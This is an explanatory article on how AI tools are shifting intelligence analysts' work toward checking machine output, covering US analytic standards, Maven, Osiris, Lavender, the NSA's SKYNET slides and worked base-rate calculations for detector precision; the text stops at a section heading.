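# How AI is changing the intelligence analyst's work from interpreting data to judging machine output

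## What does an intelligence analyst do, and what do machines now hand over?

An intelligence analyst works for a government or its armed forces, studies information about foreign states, armed groups and other threats, and writes judgements that officials and commanders use to make decisions. *AI and Expertise*, an article by a US counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or watch its missile units at first hand, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them.

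Computers have helped with this work for decades, mostly by storing, sorting and searching data. Software now also produces claims: that a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher, that one tip deserves attention before another, that a coup is unlikely this year. The analyst has to decide whether to believe these claims.

### From collection to finished intelligence

The United States has eighteen intelligence agencies and offices, together called the Intelligence Community. Its public guide, *How the IC Works*, describes the work as a cycle of six steps. In the planning step, policymakers set priorities. Agencies then collect information from satellites and other sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and openly available material. Much of it is unusable at first, so specialists process it by decoding messages, translating broadcasts and preparing imagery. Analysts examine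 the result, add context and combine it into assessments. Agencies then disseminate the assessments to readers and, in the evaluation step, gather their reactions for the next round. In practice the steps overlap, and evaluation goes on throughout.

Raw intelligence is material that nobody has yet examined thoroughly. Finished intelligence is an assessment that an agency has reviewed and sent to decision-makers.

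A single-source analyst knows one kind of collection well. An imagery analyst can tell a shadow from a trench and knows what a base looked like last winter. An analyst of intercepts knows the speakers, their slang and whether they suspect that someone is listening. An all-source analyst combines reports from all these specialists into one judgement. All-source analysts have therefore always depended on other people's interpretations of the evidence, but they could phone whoever made an interpretation and ask about it.

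### What a sound assessment must contain

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issues rules for them in numbered Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). The main one for analysts is ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under it, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards. In plain words, an analyst must:

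1. describe how good the sources, data and methods are, including the possibility of deception;
2. state how uncertain each main judgement is, and why;
3. keep apart what the reporting contains, what the analyst assumes and what the analyst concludes;
4. weigh other plausible explanations and name the signs that would make them more or less likely;
5. address what the reader needs to know and what follows from it;
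6. put the main message first and argue for it clearly, with the contrary evidence included;
7. explain whether the judgement has changed since earlier assessments;
8. be as accurate as the information allows, without dodging hard calls for fear of being wrong;
9. use maps, charts or images where they explain better than text.

For the second standard ODNI fixes the vocabulary. Each term commits the analyst to a range of probability.

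| Term | Accepted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands are so broad that "likely" covers both a judgement barely more probable than not and one that should come true almost four times in five. A critic writing in 2026 in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, calls the scale prone to misunderstanding and wants to replace it.

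Likelihood is the probability of an event, such as a missile unit having moved, while analytic confidence describes how well supported the judgement is. That support depends on the amount and quality of the reporting, the soundness of the reasoning and how well the analyst understands the subject. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst who gives a coup in a poorly covered country the same even chance may have very low confidence in that figure, and one good report could change it a lot. To keep readers from confusing the two measures, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

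A second directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), also from 2015, requires an analyst to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. The note must identify who produced the information and when, and give a reader with the right clearance enough detail to find it. It should cite the most original source in usable form rather than a summary. A source descriptor covers factors that affect the source's credibility, such as its access, motives or age, or the chance of deception. ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a short statement on the sources as a whole, identifying which matter most, which corroborate each other and which conflict. If a source is likely to vanish, like a web post or a chat session, the agency must generally keep a record of it for at least a year. In a crisis,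 an agency may issue an assessment without full sourcing, but must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days.

There is no public sign that ICD 203 or ICD 206 was revised in 2025 or 2026. ODNI made technical amendments to ICD 203 in 2022 and 2023, but these concerned its complaints office and annual training and did not change the nine standards. A July 2026 copy of the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists 2025 amendments to two personnel directives and none to ICD 203 or 206. That is weak evidence by itself, since the list also omits the earlier amendments to ICD 203. An archived copy of ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included both directives in late July 2026, but under a notice that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction", so a revision may be coming.

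In December 2024 ODNI issued a supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, for citing public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it covers the citation of AI-generated reporting, from classification models as well as generative systems. Judging by its title, however, it does not seem to cover a detector that runs on classified imagery. McMahon (2024) points out in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that ICD 203 has no explicit rule on technology. McMahon, a serving US intelligence analyst who wrote the report during a fellowship at Harvard, wants ODNI to amend the directive.

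### Why the rules exist

Two failures produced the American standards. US agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq had active weapons of mass destruction programmes. In 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. A presidential commission on the Iraq failure, the WMD Commission, reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons. It blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis, and the agencies' failure to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions and how little on good evidence. The third tradecraft standard addresses that last complaint in almost the same words. ODNI issued the first version of ICD 203 in 2007.

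Between 1978 and 1986, the CIA officer Richards Heuer wrote a series of articles for the agency's analysts, applying findings from cognitive psychology to their work. The CIA later published them as a book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). A summary of his ideas in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) begins with the claim that the human mind deals badly with uncertainty, both the ordinary uncertainty of complex problems and the uncertainty that adversaries create through concealment and deception. People also see information more vividly when it confirms a judgement they already hold than when it contradicts it.

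Heuer thought that knowing about the bias does little to remove it, so he proposed deliberate techniques to counter it. For example, listing several hypotheses and checking each piece of evidence against all of them makes it harder for analysts to collect support only for the one they started with. The fourth tradecraft standard requires analysts to follow a version of this advice.

Heuer was writing about people who interpret reports. His advice also applies to people who check software's output, because a machine's answer can give analysts an initial judgement before they have examined any evidence.

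### Four kinds of machine output

Analysts have long used software to process data, as McMahon notes; databases were routine when ODNI drafted ICD 203. But more interpretation now goes into the material before it reaches the analyst. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, the intelligence community's AI directive of January 2025, defines AI by its "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Finer categories are more useful to analysts because each kind of machine output needs a different check.

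A **detection** is a claim that something is present in the data. The usual example is an aircraft or vehicle that software has marked in a satellite image. The analyst has to ask whether the object is there and labeled correctly, and what the software may have missed in the images it left unmarked.

Some software puts cases in order by giving each a **score or ranking**. The FBI uses AI to help identify and prioritise the tips it receives, according to McMahon. The analyst needs to know what the score measures and what is near the bottom of the list. A tip with a low score may contain the best information of the week, and nobody will learn that the ranking was wrong unless someone opens it.

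A **forecast** attaches a probability to a future event. A model might give a 15 per cent chance of fighting on a certain border within three months. Whether fighting then breaks out is weak evidence of the forecast's quality, since events with a 15 per cent chance do happen. An analyst can learn more by checking the model's calibration, which means checking whether, over many forecasts of 15 per cent, the event happened about 15 per cent of the time.

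**Generated text** comes from a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. It may be a summary, an answer or a draft of a whole assessment. The CIA's open-source branch has given analysts an LLM chat tool. The analyst must check whether the sources support each sentence and whether the text leaves out something that would change the judgement. Fluent prose makes this harder. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

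### A suspected launcher, without and with the machines

Take an invented case. A satellite photographs a garrison, and beside a shed stands a long vehicle with a net over its rear half.

Without AI, an imagery analyst finds the vehicle by looking through the pictures. She measures it, compares its outline with photographs of known launchers and checks earlier images of the same yard. It could be a mobile crane, a fuel truck or a decoy. The cab and the length fit a launcher, so she reports a probable launcher and adds that the net hides the part that would show whether it is one.

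Her report goes to an all-source analyst. He also has an intercept in which an officer of the local missile brigade asks for extra fuel, and a human source whose access is uncertain has reported that an exercise begins next week. He considers whether the brigade is exercising, preparing a test launch or staging a deception. In his assessment he writes that the brigade has likely moved a launcher to the garrison, where "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. In a separate sentence he gives his confidence as low, because the judgement depends on one partly obstructed image and the other reporting contains no mention of a launcher. He states his assumption that the vehicle belongs to this brigade, and cites the image report, the intercept and the human source in endnotes.

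With a detector, software scans every image from the satellite's pass and draws a box around the same vehicle, with the label "launcher" and the figure 0.87. The imagery analyst now starts from the software's claim and has to check it against the photograph. She may never open the images in which the software marked nothing. The figure is a value that the model computes from the pixels. It need not be a likelihood or an analytic confidence in the sense of ICD 203, although 0.87 would fall in ODNI's "very likely" band and engineers often call such a number a confidence score. How often a detection with that value is correct depends on the detector's error rates and on how common launchers are in the images it scans. The label needs checking too, because software trained to recognise only launchers, tanks and lorries cannot label a vehicle "crane".

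The all-source analyst then gives a language model the alert, the intercept, the human source's report and last year's assessments, and asks for a draft. The model produces a sentence in the right style: the brigade has deployed a launcher to the garrison for an exercise, as multiple sources confirm. The analyst has to check each part of the sentence against the sources. The image shows a vehicle, but "deployed" implies an order that nobody observed. The intercept is about fuel and doesn't confirm a launcher. The claim about an exercise comes from a single source whose access is uncertain, and the draft doesn't mention the net.

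McMahon gives a parallel from surveillance work. A tool that summarises a team's notes should report that the driver ran red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, and keep those facts separate from the conclusion that he drove "evasively". A tool that cites its sources and marks its assumptions makes this kind of checking quicker, but the analyst still has to open the sources. Under ICD 206, the endnote should lead to the image report or the intercept, not to the model's draft.

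The draft also contains no rival explanation. *After the Intelligence Cycle* (2026), an essay in The Cipher Brief, observes that finished documents usually leave out the alternatives an analyst considered. Working unaided, the two analysts had at least thought about the crane and the decoy and could answer questions about them. If the all-source analyst accepts the draft as it stands, nobody may have considered either.

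## How far has the analyst's work changed so far?

Software has taken over much of the work before an analyst's judgement, such as finding objects in imagery, transcribing speech, translating it and ranking reports for attention, and in the last few years it has also begun to write text. American agencies publish almost nothing about how often these tools err or how often analysts overrule them. Outsiders rely mainly on officials' speeches, leaks, and articles by current and former intelligence officers.

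### Detection, translation and summaries

Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording more video than military analysts could watch. Its first software used computer vision to mark objects such as vehicles and people in footage from the campaign against Islamic State. After staff protests, Google, one of the contractors, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, but the programme grew without it. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over most of Maven's imagery work.

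Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that members of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could identify a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the Maven software, and below 30 per cent for Maven in snow. These figures came from the corps, not from a published test, and newer models may do much better.

NGA has since removed the analyst from some of its products. In mid-2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said that the agency was starting to send commanders machine-generated products in a fixed format, with no human involved in making or distributing them. In the example of the suspected launcher, a commander would receive the box and its label before any imagery analyst had looked at the yard. Deciding whether to believe the label now falls to the people who tested the model beforehand, or to the commander.

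The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, automated part of its language work before Maven existed. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Intercept in 2015 describe software that converted intercepted speech into rough, searchable text. An analyst could search for a word and listen only to the calls that seemed to contain it. This saved a lot of time, but she would probably never hear a call in which the software had garbled the word.

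Tools built on language models came later. Osiris, the chat tool from the CIA's open-source branch, summarizes public and commercial material with references to the sources and answers follow-up questions. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that thousands of analysts across the eighteen agencies were using it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the armed forces, has its own chat tool, ChatDIA. RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026) quotes a report, sourced to former officials, that the NSA has rolled out a desktop AI tool called "Ask Mary". Little is public about what analysts ask ChatDIA or Ask Mary, or what they do with the answers.

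*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that some managers of analysts had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. Many practitioners saw generative AI as one more piece of software to learn. Osiris could still spread, because cautious managers allowed AI to summarise public material.

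### The CIA's first AI-generated report

On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said publicly that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

Other outlets made a stronger claim. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report written "without human involvement". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it the agency's first fully autonomous intelligence report. Neither article quotes Ellis using such words. He may have claimed that nobody took part, or only that a machine wrote the text, in which case an officer could still have chosen the question, selected the sources and read the result before it went out.

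None of the three articles gives the report's subject or its sources, so it is also unclear what kind of report this was. Agencies use the word for both a raw account from one source and a finished assessment. A program that turns a foreign broadcast into a formatted report is processing data. It would be a far bigger change if a machine alone wrote an assessment of whether a government will survive the year, because that is the all-source analyst's job.

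The figure of 300 projects doesn't show much about daily work either. The Decoder says that the CIA tested them and mentions data processing and translation among their uses, but analysts may never use a tool the CIA has tested.

Ellis gave more detail about the future. He wants to build AI "coworkers" into the software analysts already use, and Semafor reports a target of putting them in every analytic platform within two years. The coworkers would sort incoming material, flag trends, edit drafts, check them against the tradecraft standards and help write key judgements, the main conclusions of an assessment. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

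### British and Israeli practice

In September 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, wrote in the Financial Times that both services were using generative AI to summarise material, help generate ideas and find important information in large volumes of data. They gave no figures for how many people used it or how well it worked.

More is known about Israeli practice, through leaks that the Israeli military disputes. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the military had used a system called Lavender to score residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, often checking only that the person was a man. The military denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database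 for cross-checking sources. In March 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was building a language model from intercepted Arabic conversations.

If the officers' account of Lavender is right, their analytic work had shrunk to approving or rejecting a machine's output, with almost no time to do it. But Lavender is a wartime targeting system, so we can infer little from it about how a British or American analyst writes an assessment of a foreign government.

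### The 2026 reorganisations

In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told US intelligence agencies to acquire and deploy AI faster. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) presents the reorganisations at the CIA and NSA as a response. But part of the CIA's reorganisation began before the memorandum, because Ellis had already spoken in April about the agency's new mission center for cyber operations and its new framework for buying technology.

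CIA director John Ratcliffe described to a technology industry audience how the agency has turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which looks after cybersecurity, data and infrastructure (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). The new directorate is not responsible for open-source work, and Ratcliffe did not say who now runs tools such as Osiris.

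Two other parts of the speech matter more to analysts. The CIA is standardising its data so that officers can find and combine more of it, and it wants to complete most technology purchases within six months. Before Ratcliffe took over, he said, buying a new system and assessing its security often took three years or more. He also said the agency would not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology. Tools that arrive sooner may be less thoroughly tested, which would leave analysts with more errors to catch.

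General Joshua Rudd is creating five mission centers at the NSA, including one for AI. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that they will replace existing directorates to get intelligence to battlefields faster. *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (Infobae, 2026), a Spanish version of the Washington Post's report, leaves open whether the centers will replace the old divisions or sit on top of them. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the reorganization is expected to start in October, and Collins reports that the new structure should be fully working in January 2027.

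These accounts rely on unnamed officials, and the NSA did not answer the Post's request for comment. The accounts name the new centers but don't explain what analysts there will do differently. One current and one former official told Matishak that the NSA's leaders expect the speed of the change to "break things".

### Has the role itself changed?

Debora Pfaff, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, thinks the analyst's work has changed. In her June 2026 article warning about authoritative-sounding text, she starts from the idea that analysis is a kind of thinking, and that people think with the help of colleagues and tools. Better sensors and faster computers changed the material analysts worked on, but people still argued over the evidence and reached the conclusions themselves.

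Pfaff argues that generative AI becomes part of the analyst's reasoning. It proposes hypotheses, summarises evidence, and can influence the analysis at every stage, starting with how the analyst frames the question. Pfaff therefore calls it a co-author of the analysis. A busy analyst may accept its text uncritically, and the analyst's role then shifts from sole sensemaker to "arbiter of synthetic cognition", someone who judges a machine's reasoning.

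Pfaff also expects AI to affect the people around the analyst. Junior analysts learn when mentors question their drafts, and this may happen less often if a model does the drafting. Models also tend to steer people towards the most common interpretation, while the standards require analysts to consider others. Reviewers have to assess a text without knowing which parts of the reasoning came from a person.

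She makes five recommendations:

1. Require analysts to mark what AI contributed and to describe the prompts they used.
2. Enforce methods that keep human thinking central, such as devil's advocacy and a formal route for dissent.
3. Use several models together with human judgement, so that analysts do not all converge on the same answer.
4. Train analysts to recognise AI's limitations, including invented facts, bias and overconfidence.
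5. Keep logs, validate outputs and review cases in which an AI-derived judgement led to a mistake.

Ellison's *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* also argues for the kind of training in the fourth recommendation. The third may happen for other reasons, since Ellis wants the CIA to buy from several AI companies so that no single supplier can restrict what the agency does. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may share some. The fifth recommendation would do the most to settle the argument about the analyst's role, because a log could show how often analysts changed or rejected a model's output.

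In a short research note, Pfaff argues from theories of cognition, without measurements of analysts at work. The phrase "sole sensemaker" also overstates how independently all-source analysts used to work. Her stronger point is that analysts may see the model's hypothesis before forming their own, in which case Heuer's warning about judgements already held applies to that hypothesis.

Ellis describes a more modest change. He said in April that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Yet he also wants it to help write key judgements, and choosing an assessment's main conclusion is a large part of the thinking. His description is accurate if an analyst reaches the conclusion and asks the software to phrase it, but not if the software proposes the conclusion and the analyst looks for reasons to disagree. Both would count as help with drafting, and Ellis did not say which he meant.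 Ratcliffe reserves a broader role for people, saying that only they "can decide which path to follow", but an officer could make that final choice after doing little of the analysis behind it.

Martin describes intelligence as work that officials delegate to analysts. An analyst who gives part of that work to software delegates it again. On this account, whether the software reasons matters less than whether the analyst can explain to the official what she handed over and why she accepted the result.

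### Proposals to rebuild the process

Some intelligence officers think adding tools to the existing process doesn't go far enough. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that the US agencies could become obsolete before they notice. He wants new investment and policy to support what he calls "software-defined intelligence", which he intends to change the whole craft of intelligence, not just analysis.

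*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and her two co-authors work on strategy at the agency. They would replace the step-by-step intelligence cycle with teams of people and AI systems that collect, analyse and disseminate intelligence at the same time. They expect the change to come in three phases. In the first, AI takes over repetitive work, and officers supervise the systems and verify their outputs instead of processing data by hand. In the second, AI works with officers to develop hypotheses under their guidance. In the third, AI monitors world events and helps to plan operations that influence adversaries, while people concentrate on oversight and final decisions.

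The first phase resembles what the agencies report now. The later two fit badly with the present rules and depend on technical advances that Grunspan and colleagues acknowledge have not happened yet. In the second phase, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps" in the reporting. An analyst who did that without saying so would break the standard that requires analysts to distinguish reporting from assumption. The teams would also act without referring decisions to superiors, and Grunspan and colleagues do not explain who would review an assessment that changes continuously.

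Russo (2026) argues in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* that a system built to shape what adversaries do, as well as to understand them, blurs the line between analysis and advocacy for a policy or operation. ODNI requires analysts to stay independent of such aims. The objection has force with or without AI, since a team that has planned an influence campaign has a reason to conclude that it is working.

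The Cipher Brief's essay on the end of the intelligence cycle proposes making analysts' recorded reasoning the product, in place of the finished document. Analysts would keep a searchable log of the hypotheses they considered and the weaknesses they found in their sources, and AI would make the log practical to maintain. The log would meet part of Pfaff's demand for audits, but it would also be worth stealing, because it would reveal more than a record of analysts' searches. Those searches alone could reveal an agency's priorities and blind spots, according to a security adviser quoted in IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*. The article describes an intrusion, disclosed in November 2026, into an unclassified system that the CIA and ODNI use for open-source analysis. Officials have not said what the intruders saw.

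### Which doubts from 2024 still hold?

In March 2024, *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, published a sceptical article by a former defence intelligence officer. He accepted that generative AI might take over routine updates and summaries if people checked them, but he thought it irresponsible to rush it into the agencies' most sensitive systems.

Some of his doubts now look out of date. He thought that, given good sources, a model could produce passable generalisations and rudimentary conclusions. By April 2026, Defense One notes, Anthropic was claiming that an unreleased model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. That is a company's claim about its own product, but other engineers can test whether a flaw is real, and finding one takes more than paraphrase. He also cited some researchers' suggestion that models trained on AI-generated text might eventually lose the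 ability to form coherent sentences, but the models now in use write fluently.

His worry about invented quotations and citations still applies, though in a different form. He described a model as a calculator that predicts the next word from its training text. Many current tools also retrieve documents and cite them, so an analyst can open the source and check the answer against it. The model can still misread the document or leave out an inconvenient part.

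Two of his other arguments do not depend on how capable the models are. Intelligence questions often concern what a foreign leader intends, and the leader may not have decided yet. An adversary may also have planted the evidence. Testing can show whether a software flaw found by a model is real, but there may be no clear answer for years on whether an assessment of a leader's intentions was right. The article also warned that people become careless when a good tool does most of the work, and greater accuracy could make that worse.

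### What has moved, and what agencies have only announced

The public evidence is strongest for tasks near the beginning of the process. It becomes thin once the task involves writing a judgement.

| Task | Public evidence | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Marking objects in imagery | In use through Maven; NGA sends some products without an analyst's involvement | Current error rates |
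| Transcribing and translating | Leaked NSA documents; CIA projects in 2025, according to The Decoder | Errors that hid a message from analysts |
| Ranking material for attention | The FBI ranks tips with AI, according to McMahon; Ellis plans more at the CIA | What the low-ranked items contained |
| Summarising public material | Thousands of Osiris users by 2024 | How often users open the cited sources |
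| Writing first drafts | At least one CIA report | How much people changed, and whether it was finished intelligence |
| Comparing drafts with tradecraft standards | An announced plan in Defense One | Whether a tool can do more than spot missing notes and likelihood terms |
| Managing teams of AI agents | A forecast by Ellis; a proposal by Grunspan and colleagues | Whether any trial has taken place |

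Pfaff's term "arbiter" therefore fits some imagery work today. For all-source analysts it remains mostly a prediction, because no agency has said what share of its finished assessments began as machine drafts. The speeches by Ratcliffe and Ellis are weak evidence because both men had reason to sound ambitious. Ratcliffe was addressing companies that he hopes will work with the CIA, and Ellis spoke at an event run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which co-published the 2024 report predicting that AI would transform analysis. The speeches could also understate the change, since the agencies may use AI on classified material far more than they admit.

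## How can an analyst check a detection, a risk score or a forecast?

The figure of 0.87 beside the suspected launcher means little until the analyst knows the detector's error rates and how common launchers are. An alert from the same detector can be probably right where launchers are common and probably wrong where they are rare.

### False alarms, misses and thresholds

A detector makes a false positive, or false alarm, when it raises an alert for something that isn't there, for example by labelling a crane as a launcher. It makes a false negative, or miss, when a real launcher gets no alert. Engineers summarise these errors in three rates:

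- **Recall** is the share of real launchers that get an alert. A recall of 90 per cent means that the detector misses 10 per cent.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of all the other vehicles that get an alert.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are right.

People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision, the share of alerts that are correct. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent means that the software wrongly flags one harmless vehicle in 100, not that 99 alerts in 100 are right. Where harmless vehicles vastly outnumber launchers, false alerts can far outnumber correct ones.

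Most detectors compute a score for each object and raise an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more launchers but also produces more false alarms. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since software that marks every vehicle as a launcher has a recall of 100 per cent.

### A hundred launchers among 100,000 vehicles

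Suppose a satellite photographs 100,000 vehicles and 100 of them are launchers, a base rate of one in a thousand. A detector scans the images with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, which most buyers would consider good.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

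Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are right, so the precision is about 8 per cent. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the same answer without a count of vehicles:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With these figures, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0009. The denominator is 0.0009 + (0.01 × 0.999), or 0.01089. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives about 0.083.

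The alert is still useful because it raises the chance that this vehicle is a launcher from one in a thousand to about one in twelve, and the analyst has 1,089 vehicles to examine instead of 100,000. But an alert only justifies examining the vehicle. An analyst who reported every alert as a launcher would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

The same detector performs very differently when the base rate changes:

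| Launchers per 100,000 vehicles | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |

A developer who tests the software on images in which half the vehicles are launchers can truthfully report a precision of 99 per cent. A customer who runs the same software over a whole country, where launchers are a much smaller share of vehicles, will get 8 per cent or less.

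A stricter threshold reduces false alerts, but the software misses more launchers. If a stricter setting cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent and recall to 60 per cent, the software produces 60 true alerts and 100 false ones, a precision of about 38 per cent, but it misses 40 launchers instead of 10. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a missed launcher could do, and the commander may judge that differently from the engineer who set the threshold.

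Analysts can improve on the country-wide figure because they know where the vehicle is. The detector flags 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of other vehicles, so an alert multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 90. Across the country, the odds start at 1 to 999 and an alert raises them to 90 to 999. At the garrison of a missile brigade, perhaps one long vehicle in twenty is a launcher, so the odds start at 1 to 19 and an alert raises them to 90 to 19, which is a probability of 83 per cent.

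That calculation assumes that the false-positive rate at the garrison is still 1 per cent. Garrisons are full of fuel trucks and cranes, which look more like launchers than family cars do. If the rate there is 5 per cent, the probability drops to about 49 per cent. So the analyst needs error rates for the kinds of vehicles found at a garrison, because an average over all traffic may mislead her.

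### What a human reviewer adds, and what nobody reviews

Suppose an imagery analyst checks all 1,089 alerts from the country-wide scan and accepts 90 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 81 launchers and about 50 other vehicles, so precision rises from 8 to about 62 per cent.

This works because she judges the photograph independently. If she sees the machine's label first and it sways her, she may accept 20 per cent of the false alerts. She then passes on the same 81 launchers with about 200 other vehicles, so the precision is only 29 per cent even though there is still a human in the loop.

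Her 5 per cent error rate also has to come from a test on the kind of images the software flags. The false alerts she sees are vehicles the software has already misidentified, and whatever caused its mistake, such as a net or a shadow at an awkward angle, may mislead her too. A test on ordinary photographs would probably understate her error rate.

Reviewing alerts does not find the launchers the software missed. Ten of the 100 launchers produced no alert, and the analyst wrongly rejected nine more, so the final report lacks 19. Checking a random sample of the unmarked vehicles is an inefficient way to find the ten, because they are among 98,911 vehicles and a sample of 1,000 has less than a one in ten chance of containing even one. It is more efficient to insert images of known launchers into the stream and count how many the software marks, or to start from a different source, such as an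 intercept that places a launcher somewhere, and check whether the software marked it.

### SKYNET and the search for couriers

The launcher figures are invented, but the NSA faced a harder version of the same problem in Pakistan. The agency's leaked slides, *SKYNET* (dated June 2012, made public in 2015), describe an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders in mobile phone records. These records show when and where someone used a phone, but not what anyone said. The team had seven phones of known couriers and wanted to find others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million.

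It used a random forest, an algorithm that combines the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions about travel and calling habits. To test it, the team left out one known courier at a time, trained the model on the others and checked how highly it scored the missing one. At a threshold where it missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of ordinary phones. The team then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

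These rates are far lower than the launcher detector's, but 0.18 per cent of 55 million people is about 99,000, as Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated, and 0.008 per cent is 4,400. Nobody knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the better model would flag 500 of them along with 4,400 other people, a precision of about 10 per cent. If there were 100, the precision would be about 1 per cent.

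Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized how the NSA tested its model. In Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*, he pointed out that the agency had very few known terrorists to work with, and said that its assessment would be worthless if it had trained and tested the model on the same records. He did not object to the algorithm, random forests, which SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reports he called a good one.

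The slides show that the team held out each known courier, which answers part of that objection. They do not make clear whether the 100,000 random phones used to measure the false-alarm rate were also used to train the model. If they were, the model could have learned to recognise those particular phones as harmless, and the true rate among the other 55 million would be higher.

Ball's point about numbers is harder to answer. The model found three of seven couriers, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 10 to 80 per cent. The lower false-alarm rate amounts to eight phones out of 100,000. The choice of extra training examples was circular, because the team kept only phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns and then used them to teach the model which travel patterns were interesting. The extra examples also made the results slightly worse on another of the team's measures,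 which gives a higher score when the model places a known courier near the top of its list.

The team also counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the NSA was already monitoring. It found 21, whereas a random selection would have included fewer than one, and took this as a sign that it was on the right track. That may be true, but a match with the agency's earlier suspicions is useful only to the extent that those suspicions were correct. The comparison also does not show whether the model was right about the other 479 phones.

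One high-scoring phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job took him to conflict areas to interview militants. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. His case shows that a reader may take a score to mean more than the model measures. He did travel like a courier, so the score could describe his phone accurately without being evidence that he carried messages or belonged to any group.

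Ars Technica suggested in February 2016 that SKYNET might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people and contributed to their deaths in drone strikes. The courier slides contain no evidence that it contributed to deaths. The team called its results preliminary and examined a short list of top scores, so 99,000 is not a count of people anyone investigated. It remains unknown whether the NSA put the model into regular use, which threshold it chose, or what other evidence an analyst needed before acting on a score.

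### Why a laboratory score may not hold in the field

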